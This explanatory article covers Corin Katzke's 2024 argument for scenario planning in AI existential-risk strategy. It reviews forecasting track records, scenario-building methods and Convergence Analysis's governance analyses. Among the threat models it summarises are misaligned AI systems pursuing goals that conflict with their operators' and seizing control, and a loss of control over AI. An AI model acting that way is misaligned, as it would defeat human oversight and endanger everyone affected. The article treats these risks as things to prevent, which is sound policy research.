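# Scenario planning and forecasting for AI existential risk: Corin Katzke's 2024 argument

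## Why did Corin Katzke propose scenario planning for AI existential risk?

In February 2024, Corin Katzke argued that people who study existential risk from AI should use scenario planning, because he thought predictions of how AI will develop were too unreliable to base a strategy on. He was writing for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI strategy and governance. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future such as lasting disempowerment or dystopia. The more usual approach is to predict how AI will develop and pick the strategy that suits the prediction. Scenario planning is a family of methods for judging a strategy against several plausible futures instead.

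A point forecast is a single predicted value, such as "transformative AI arrives in 2040". Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to different outcomes, such as a 10% chance of TAI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. A scenario is a plausible future that a planner defines by fixing a few uncertain features of the world, for example that TAI arrives within five years and is hard to make safe. Katzke calls these features strategic parameters, a term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. A scenario doesn't need a probability, and a planner can work with one without expecting it to happen.

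### The argument

Katzke's case has five steps.

1. AI experts disagree widely about the future of AI, and the wording of a question changes their answers.
2. Skilled forecasters do little better, because they have no set of similar past events to reason from.
3. Experts and forecasters who spent months debating each other still did not agree about the risk from AI.
4. AI governance therefore cannot choose between strategies on the strength of forecasts alone.
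5. So researchers should also test strategies across several plausible futures.

Katzke proposes scenario planning both as a complement to forecasting and as a way to find the right questions to forecast. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so planners have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Suppose a treaty would help only if transformative AI is at least ten years away. Planners then need to estimate the probability of that, but they don't need to predict the exact date.

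Katzke's argument works only if forecasts are poor but not worthless. If they carried no information, a planner whose two best strategies succeeded in different scenarios would have no way to choose between them. A probabilistic forecast already covers many futures, so the argument has force only if the probabilities are unreliable, and how unreliable they are is an empirical question.

### What experts and forecasters had managed by 2023

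Katzke's evidence about experts comes from the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in the fall of 2023 who had published in leading AI venues the year before. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect them to be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

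Wording may not explain the whole gap, because only the task question told people to assume no major disruption to science, and the occupation question came after several others about particular jobs. In a cleaner comparison, Grace and colleagues gave one random group fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave another fixed years and asked for probabilities. On the same question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

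Katzke quotes a survey of AI researchers, which concluded that they are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". Disagreement between the researchers is the milder problem, because individual errors can cancel out in the average. The more serious problem is that the average itself shifts. It changes with the wording of the question, and the combined date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year over the previous six.

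Forecasters who are not AI experts have a different problem. They usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a reference class of similar cases. For example, they can estimate a president's chance of re-election from how often earlier presidents won it. Katzke points out that they can't do this for TAI, because there are no past cases of humanity going through its arrival.

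Katzke's main evidence of how far this handicap affects scores is a tournament on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from thousands of people. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions there about AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Under the scoring rule, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range gets zero, and higher is better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, against 2.17 for all questions on the site that asked for a number or date. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread. Prieto's summary was that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

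Prieto had doubts about some of the questions, though. Several were about how many preprints would appear in some subfield within about six months, which may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Others were about a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for simulations rather than AI. Forecasters may have scored low partly because they were trying to predict noise. They also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and publications.

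Metaculus had published its own, more favourable analysis two months earlier. It covered all the AI questions on the site with known answers, including 64 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus graded the yes-or-no questions by Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The ordinary combined forecast on Metaculus scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

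A well-calibrated forecaster who never gave a probability above 71% or below 29% would average about 0.207. Such forecasts are informative, but only modestly. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. In a simulation, Metaculus found that perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus did better on 88 questions about numbers and dates, scoring 0.096 on a related measure where an even spread of probability would have scored 0.172.

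Katzke reports the 0.207 in a footnote and declines to say whether it counts as narrow. Katzke claims in the post that forecasters fail to predict AI *reliably* and that they do worse on AI than on other subjects. Metaculus and Prieto both agree with the second claim, but neither analysis would support the stronger claim that the forecasts are useless.

### The existential risk tournament

Combining the two kinds of knowledge might fix all this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, tried something close to this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts, most of them in fields related to existential risk. They made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and argued with one another in teams,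 and they could win money for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median estimate for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, of 6% among subject experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups did not converge, and few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

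Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that participants may not have converged because they mainly looked for support for what they already believed. Careful reasoners who shared their evidence for four months should have moved closer together. People seeking confirmation would be especially unlikely to do so on questions about a future so distant that they would never be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

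A reader commenting on Katzke's post offered a simpler explanation, quoting Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament. McCluskey had not noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. The experts seemed to have qualified by publishing something respectable on a catastrophic risk, which could be nuclear or biological. Many superforecasters suspected that the recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely.

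If McCluskey is right, this was a weak test of Katzke's third step, because much of the AI expertise was missing from the tournament. Another reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Yet the reader who quoted McCluskey was not optimistic about a better-run version, for a reason that leads to Katzke's conclusion without relying on the tournament. In that reader's view, it is very hard to predict AI publicly in more detail than by extrapolating spending, hardware prices and scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's performance and the resources that go into it), and the people who can do better mostly work at the leading labs, where the details are secret.

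The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together AI-risk sceptics and people concerned about the risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart. They were closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly may have been about how soon and how badly.

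### How forecasts have fared since

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

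| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by much more. This fits what Prieto had found in the 2019 questions and the results of an earlier contest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters in that contest, in 2021, expected the top MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Consistent errors in one direction are in one way encouraging for forecasting, because people can learn to correct for them.

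Katzke's premise gets more mixed support from the tournament's 38 questions as a whole, which also covered energy, climate technology and weapons. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend line. The choice of questions favored the simple rules somewhat, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, a planner who needs a rough estimate of where things will stand in two years can get one by extending the current trend.

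Newer forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. One question was about the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that an AI system can finish with 80% success, as tracked by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

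The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone with the typical expert's views would therefore put only about 40% on AGI by 2050, and would reach even odds some years later.

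Here the two groups' forecasts are close, unlike in the tournament, but the date is still uncertain. The experts' answers imply a 25% chance that AGI arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Someone designing a regulator or planning a research programme would want to do quite different things at the two ends of that range. Question wording also remains a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel's first results, after readers objected to the framing of one question.

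Individual forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dates that named people have given for AGI. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but these changes are awkward for an institution that has to commit to a ten-year strategy.

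*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reaches much the same view as Katzke. They find that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how well calibrated its methods are. They recommend treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", and they place the problem under deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. They think some inputs do have predictive value, including trends in computing power and investment. The report reviews other people's work and adds no new scores. Language models drafted most of its text, which the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised.

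### The probability of extinction

All the scores so far concern events within a few years. The most important forecast for existential risk, the probability of the catastrophe itself, can never be usefully scored. If AI causes extinction, no one will be left to score it, and if humanity reaches 2100, that will be very little evidence of who was right. The tournament's two median forecasts of extinction from AI were 3% and, from the superforecasters, 0.38%. They imply a 97% and a 99.62% chance of avoiding it, so avoiding it for 78 years would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. Yet the choice between the two forecasts could change how much a government ought to spend on the problem by a factor of eight.

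The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions that could be scored with their views of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate people gave high and low estimates of extinction risk about as often as inaccurate people did, so accuracy on these questions gives little basis for deciding whose long-run estimates to trust.

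Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the typical estimate by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters and experts, who are more used to such numbers, would probably shift less, but the institute had not tested this.

Katzke's premise is strongest on the chance that AI ends in existential catastrophe. Forecasters have no track record on that question, and the best-organised attempt to produce agreement left the two sides' views unchanged. Forecasts of AI's near-term course, by contrast, beat guessing, and some of their errors are regular enough to correct. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1%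 chance and the experts 9%.

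## How are scenarios built, and how is a strategy tested against them?

A scenario planner starts by choosing which uncertain features of the world to use as strategic parameters. Common choices are the time until transformative AI, the speed at which AI then improves, and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). Katzke notes in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) that no single set is correct, because the right parameters depend on the question.

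Some parameters are facts that nobody can change, such as whether very intelligent systems tend to have goals of their own. Others depend on human decisions, such as whether international safety standards exist. A small company has to take those standards as given, while a large government can try to create them, so the same parameter can be part of the company's scenarios and part of the government's strategy.

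### Scenarios with one or two parameters

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, the economist Korinek (2023) described three scenarios that differ only in whether and when AGI (AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can) arrives. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI automates some tasks and the affected workers move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive. In the second scenario, AGI arrives within 20 years, and in the third, within five. At the end of 2023, Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10% and urged governments to check how their economic policies would perform in all three.

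In the economic model behind these scenarios, wages rise at first in all three but collapse in the two AGI scenarios as the economy gets close to AGI. A welfare system that depends on people earning wages could therefore work well in one future and fail in the other two. Korinek suggests a small basic income that governments can scale up if needed. This would be fairly cheap if AGI never came, and if it did come, the payment system would already exist. Korinek also wants governments to watch indicators such as benchmark results, investment and wages, and to keep updating the probabilities of the scenarios, so even this simple version of scenario planning uses forecasts.

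Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts scenarios by a single parameter, how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic plans to work both on making AI systems safer and on measuring how safe they are. If the pessimistic view is right, the work on making them safer will fail, but the measurements will help convince the rest of the world to stop.

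Anthropic also points out that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. This is a problem for any plan that relies on watching indicators and changing course, because the indicators could be reassuring in the scenario where a change is most urgent. Anthropic responds by assuming that the pessimistic scenario may be true until there is enough evidence against it.

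A common method takes two parameters and two extreme values of each, which gives a 2x2 grid of four scenarios. Planners can also use intermediate values, as Katzke does by combining Korinek's three timelines with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty to get a 3x3 grid of nine scenarios. Katzke thinks a handful of scenarios may be enough for one company or one area of policy, but that broader questions need more parameters.

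A grid can reveal combination effects, where the better value of one parameter depends on the value of another. On timelines alone, AGI in 20 years seems better than AGI in five because people would have longer to prepare. But if alignment is easy, AGI might do much more good than harm, and Katzke suggests, purely as a hypothetical, that people might prefer to have it sooner. If alignment is hard, the extra 15 years could prevent a catastrophe. Slowing AI down would then help in the row where alignment is hard but delay AGI's benefits in the row where it is easy, and a planner who looked only at timelines would miss this.

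### When there are too many scenarios

The number of scenarios is found by multiplying together the number of values each parameter can take, so adding a parameter with three values triples it. Two such parameters give nine scenarios, four give 81 and six give 729. Katzke estimates that people can reason through every scenario by hand only up to about four to six parameters. Researchers have tried several ways around this limit, each with a drawback.

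Hua and Belfield (2023), in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, asked whether regulators could still enforce competition law as AI advances. They used four parameters with three values each: the capability of AI, the speed of its development, the input that matters most to progress, and the number of leading developers. A fifth parameter, with six values, covered whether those developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, but they assessed each parameter separately, which meant looking at 18 values.

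Katzke objects that assessing parameters separately hides the effects of combining them. An earlier version of the work, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), contains a good example. Hua and Belfield argue there that a single dominant developer could make enforcement easier, because regulators would find its market power easier to prove, but that very capable AI could help a company hide its market power. Separate assessments don't tell a regulator which effect would be stronger for a monopolist with very capable AI, which is one of the more worrying possibilities.

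In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) kept the combinations and used a computer to reduce them. They chose 14 parameters, including the type of AI, the region of the world that leads and the strength of international governance. They report 47 values in total, but their appendix defines 46. The miscount doesn't affect their figure of 15,116,544 combinations, which is correct for 46 values if four parameters have four values and ten have three.

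Their method is a variant of general morphological analysis. In its standard form, the planner puts the values in a table, compares every value with every other, and removes the pairs that contradict each other. This is efficient because removing a pair eliminates every scenario that contains it. For example, AI can't stay about as capable as today and also jump to superintelligence within days. Each of those values belongs to a parameter with four values, so ruling out this pair removes a sixteenth of all scenarios, or 944,784.

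Kilian and colleagues added a survey. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and others to rate how likely each value was and how much it would affect society and security, and they received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. For each pair of values they averaged the scores. After they removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 were left. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort these into groups with similar scores. The algorithm doesn't determine how many groups there should be; the user does. They settled on four and wrote a story for each:

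- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, progress is slow, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- *Accelerating Change*: technology companies gain power at the expense of states, and AI changes faster than institutions can handle.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: powerful capabilities arise from many limited AI systems that interact.
- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a sudden jump in capability within 20 years.

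Katzke likes that this method produces a manageable number of scenarios from a large number of parameters, but considers it a weakness that the scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. A commenter on the post disputed this weakness. The averaging is also a problem. AGI got a likelihood score of 0.51 and a competitive race to develop it got 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could be at most 0.51.

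The scores can't be ordinary probabilities, because the likelihoods for advanced AI arriving within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and after more than 40 years add up to 151%. Respondents also rated each value independently and never judged whether two values would go together, so the scores don't establish that the four futures are the most likely of the 15 million. The four may still be useful stories to test a policy against, and Kilian and colleagues say they did not aim to predict a specific path.

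*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by Clarke and colleagues, maps the main disagreements about AI risk and how they relate to each other. By Katzke's count, the map has 26 parameters, each with its own sub-parameters. An arrow from one parameter to another means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second. For instance, whether an advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. People can add probabilities to the map and have software calculate the results.

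Because the map leads all the way to catastrophe, a planner can treat a strategy as a change to one parameter and follow its effect on existential risk. Katzke counts this as an advantage, since with the other methods planners have to work out separately what each scenario means for existential risk. But the map is fragile. Someone has to get all the connections right in advance, and Katzke doubts that a simple diagram can capture events that are complex and unprecedented. Katzke adds that safety engineers have moved away from cause-and-effect diagrams for similar reasons. That comparison is a little unfair, because the arrows on this map don't have to represent causes, but a missing arrow would still lead to the wrong answer.

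This criticism still applies to newer work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later model from the same project as the map, includes a separate distribution for how much experts' estimates vary, which helps with disagreement about the numbers but not with a mistake in the structure.

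### What counts as success

Once planners have their scenarios, they need a way to judge how a strategy does in each. Katzke suggests using threat models, which describe an existential catastrophe and the path that leads to it, and theories of victory, which describe how humanity averts one.

Katzke sorts threat models into four kinds, following *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Hendrycks and colleagues. People might misuse AI deliberately, for example to make a pandemic or keep a dictatorship in power permanently. Competition between companies or countries might push them to deploy dangerous systems that none of them wanted. Complex systems might fail by accident. Finally, AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with their operators' goals and take control. A strategy can work against one of these threats and do nothing about another. For example, perfectly obedient AI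 would solve the last problem, but a dictator could still misuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes much the same distinctions and argues that the mechanisms may differ in their causes and in the safeguards they require.

Threat models are hard to use because many of the disasters they describe would not be existential. A large cyberattack could be terrible without ending humanity's future. Planners still can't ignore it, since it might leave society less able to deal with the next threat, or serve as a warning that makes society more careful. Reducing existential risk from AI is also different from making the future go well. AI might help people prevent other catastrophes, so the strategy that minimises the risk from AI could leave the total risk higher.

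Katzke suspects that theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to achieve one outcome than to avoid a set of them. Fewer people have worked on these theories, though. Katzke reviews lists of six by Hobbhahn and colleagues and five by Räuker and Aird, which overlap a good deal.

| What averts the catastrophe | Hobbhahn and colleagues | Räuker and Aird |
|---|---|---|
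| Aligned AI | Alignment is much easier than expected, or the first powerful system is aligned by chance and helps to solve the general problem | One lab builds a minimally aligned AGI and uses it to end the period of acute risk |
| International agreement | The US and China lead effective global cooperation | An international regime monitors AI and enforces rules |
| One country's power | A government project like Apollo gets far enough ahead to invest in safety | The US, probably with allies, uses its influence to stop unsafe AI |
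| Restraint by companies | | Leading labs prioritise safety and coordinate |
| A warning | A serious accident leads to strict regulation | |
| Many partial measures | Technical and governance strategies work in combination | Humanity uses many methods and muddles through |

Two of Katzke's three tests for a theory of victory are that it should be plausible and that it should guide action, meaning that it gives people something to do. Katzke calls easy alignment "more of a hope than a plan of action", and even if alignment did prove easy, that would only deal with AI systems that have the wrong goals. Strong international regulation is a better guide to action because people can work towards it in many different scenarios.

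The last test is sustainability. Katzke thinks a good theory of victory should keep reducing the risk, not just hold it at a low level. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, so that it is 0.95% in the second year, the yearly risks add up to at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%, even over an infinite time. The total chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, about 18%, because a catastrophe can only happen once.

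A commenter on Katzke's post replied that a constant risk would be fine if it were low enough, say one catastrophe in many millions of years. Katzke agreed that this would also be sustainable. At one chance in ten million per year, the risk over a century is about one in 100,000. The commenter also thought that nearly all the difficulty is in reaching an acceptable level. Katzke was less sure, and suggested that the risk of nuclear war after the fall of the Soviet Union may have been acceptable only if it kept falling, which it did not.

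The commenter argues that the level of risk matters more than its direction, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on. The yearly risk keeps falling, but the total risk still approaches certainty because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. However, the total takes more than 200 million years to reach the 18% of the previous example, and it is only about 5% over the first century. The total risk over the period people care about is what matters, and a falling yearly risk is only one way to keep it low.

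Katzke accepts that a sustainable theory of victory may be harder to achieve in the short term. In that case, it could make sense to start with something easier that gains time.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are two scenarios, AGI in five years and AGI in 20 years, and three strategies. Strategy A consists of emergency measures that governments can take now. Strategy B builds international institutions that need a decade to become effective. Strategy C does some of both. The table gives each strategy's chance of averting catastrophe.

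| Strategy | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| C | 55% | 75% |

If the only options are A and B, a planner who wants the best worst case will choose A, because its worst result is 50% and B's is 20%. This rule needs no probabilities for the scenarios, but it ignores how much better B does if AGI takes 20 years. A planner who wants the highest overall chance of success has to estimate *p*, the probability of the five-year scenario. The overall chance of success is 0.5 + 0.1*p* with A and 0.8 − 0.6*p* with B. The two are equal when *p* is 3/7, or about 43%, and B is better when *p* is lower.

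If some forecasters put *p* at 30% and others at 60%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of this threshold and favor different choices, so a better forecast would be very valuable.

A third strategy, C, has an overall chance of success of 0.75 − 0.2*p*. It beats B when *p* is above 1/8 and beats A when *p* is below 5/6, so a forecaster who puts *p* at 30% and one who puts it at 60% can agree on C. C is a robust strategy, meaning that it does acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios, and it is never more than five percentage points worse than the best alternative. Even a rough forecast is enough to choose C here. Korinek's estimate that each scenario had a probability above 10% implies that *p* is between 1/9 and 8/9 if one sets aside business as usual. Anywhere in that range, C is either the best strategy or within two percentage points of it.

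The exercise shows planners which probability matters and how precisely they need to know it. It can also show them that inventing a better strategy would help more than improving the forecast.

The weak point is the table's chances of success, which are also forecasts, and probably harder to make than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If B had a 90% chance of success in the 20-year scenario instead of 80%, it would beat C whenever *p* was below 30%, rather than below 12.5%. Planners should vary these numbers too and check whether their preferred strategy still comes out ahead.

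## What have Convergence Analysis and others produced with the method?

In April 2024, two months after Katzke's post, Convergence Analysis published *AI Clarity*, a plan for putting the argument into practice. It describes a research programme for exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies. The researchers would first collect scenarios that other people had proposed, pick out the parameters on which the scenarios differ, and combine those parameters into new scenarios. They would then collect strategies, work out how each performs in the scenarios, and recommend the ones that "best mitigate existential risk across all plausible scenarios".

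The programme concentrated on futures in which TAI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to prepare. That is a good reason to study these futures even if they seem unlikely. Longer timelines need study too, since a strategy that suits a five-year timeline may do harm on a thirty-year one. Convergence also worried that detailed scenarios could show developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract investment to it, so it planned to focus on general insights and leave out technical details.

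Promising a strategy that works in all plausible scenarios is ambitious, but it is fair to judge the work that followed by that promise.

### Agency and theories of victory

According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, the programme produced ten articles and reports in its first year, totalling over 170 pages. Some of these were about forecasts, which scenario planners need to set their range of timelines. One reviewed predictions of when TAI will arrive, and another examined a forecasting model from the research group Epoch AI.

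*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-risk* (April 2024) describes four scenarios, based on whether TAI systems become agents (systems that pursue their own goals) and whether they seek power by default. It also proposes measures for each scenario. To use these, a planner has to either know which scenario is coming or find a measure that helps in several.

Convergence turned from threats to goals in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (June 2024). It defines a theory of victory as an endgame, which is a lasting state where existential risk from AI is negligible, and a strategy for reaching it. Convergence discusses three such theories. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely, which would require tight control of computing power. An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses AI, with the power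 to enforce safety on everyone else. Mistakes in its design could lock in a dystopia. Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but companies may have little incentive to do so, and it is hard to predict which technologies will favour defence.

Convergence finds parallels in the early nuclear age for two of the ideas behind these theories, international agreement and enforcement by a single power. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The comparison fails for defence, because a nuclear weapon can deter another one but can't stop it in flight, while AI may be useful for defence as well as attack.

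Convergence does not choose between the three theories. It requires a theory of victory to work in every plausible scenario, but the theory can include conditional plans, with one strategy if alignment is easy and another if it is hard. This is much easier than finding a single strategy that works in every scenario, but it makes prediction necessary again, because people have to recognise which scenario they are in while there is still time to act. As Anthropic had pointed out, a world where alignment is nearly impossible might look like an easy one until very late.

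The standard for the endgame also allows more risk than it seems to. Convergence suggests that the expected time until failure should be several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant yearly risk, an expected 1,000 years still leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first century.

One reader replied that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover home computers and phones, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. They thought that only an AI Leviathan could work in the long run, and that many steps towards defensive acceleration would make a Leviathan harder to build. For people who can't decide between theories, Convergence recommends actions that help several at once, such as raising public awareness and strengthening AI governance organisations. This is the closest the post comes to a robust strategy, but Convergence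 doesn't test it.

### Three strategies on one grid

The closest Convergence came to the full method was *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), which it produced with Sammy Martin of the grantmaker Polaris Ventures. It compares three strategies that, in their view, underlie most advocacy and research in AI governance:

- *Cooperative Development*: national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and many aligned AI systems together defend against dangerous ones.
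- *Strategic Advantage*: the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of its AI labs and races to build aligned TAI before anyone else.
- *Global Moratorium*: countries slow or halt the most advanced AI development to gain time for safety research and regulation.

The comparison uses two parameters. One is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, from about three years to more than 30. The other is the difficulty of alignment, from "current techniques will be enough" to "nothing will work". The table below simplifies the resulting judgements.

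| Time until TAI | Easy alignment | Moderate difficulty | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | Possibly a moratorium | Possibly a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development, sometimes Strategic Advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

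No strategy is best in every scenario. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins a race to build TAI, because nobody will be able to control it. If alignment is easy and TAI is close, the greater dangers are misuse and conflict, which a single dominant power might contain. If TAI is more than 20 years away, ordinary regulation and research have time to succeed even if alignment is hard.

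Cooperative Development comes out as the default because it has the fewest dangers of its own and is the easiest to abandon. Governments that start with it can tighten their rules into a moratorium or switch to a race. A race would destroy much of the trust needed for a later agreement. Governments could move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but if chips keep improving during the moratorium, lifting it might cause a sudden jump in capability.

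The programme came closest to delivering what it promised with its advice to start with cooperation and stay ready to switch. This advice is least reliable on very short timelines, where the analysis rules out Cooperative Development because the incentives to race or break agreements are too strong. Governments would then have to switch to another approach almost immediately.

The grid also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference between them. Outside the grid, the analysis ranks a moratorium as the hardest to bring about and Cooperative Development as the easiest, and the grid favours a moratorium most strongly where there is little time to negotiate one. These differences in feasibility could reverse the result for an organisation deciding what to campaign for. To use invented numbers, if a moratorium would avert catastrophe 80% of the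 time but had a 10% chance of adoption, campaigning for it would avert catastrophe 8% of the time. If Cooperative Development would work only 30% of the time but had a 60% chance of adoption, campaigning for it would avert catastrophe 18% of the time.

The analysis doesn't give separate dimensions to two other parameters: how fast AI improves once it can automate much of the economy, and the balance between attack and defence. It treats them as correlated with the first two, so that long timelines go with gradual progress. That is plausible on average, but it leaves out the possibility that progress is slow for 20 years and then a sudden breakthrough occurs, in which case the bottom row of the table could be badly wrong. The judgements rest on qualitative argument, without estimates of how likely each strategy is to succeed, so a reader can't tell how much better one strategy is than another.

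*The Manhattan Trap*, which Convergence published in January 2025, is directly relevant to one of the three. It argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, and that international cooperation is preferable and achievable.

### The turn to economics

The programme's other large projects mostly described futures. An exception was *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024), a paper with outside collaborators. It examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to a loss of control over AI, the theft of a model, or a biological weapon made with AI's help, but it didn't compare strategies.

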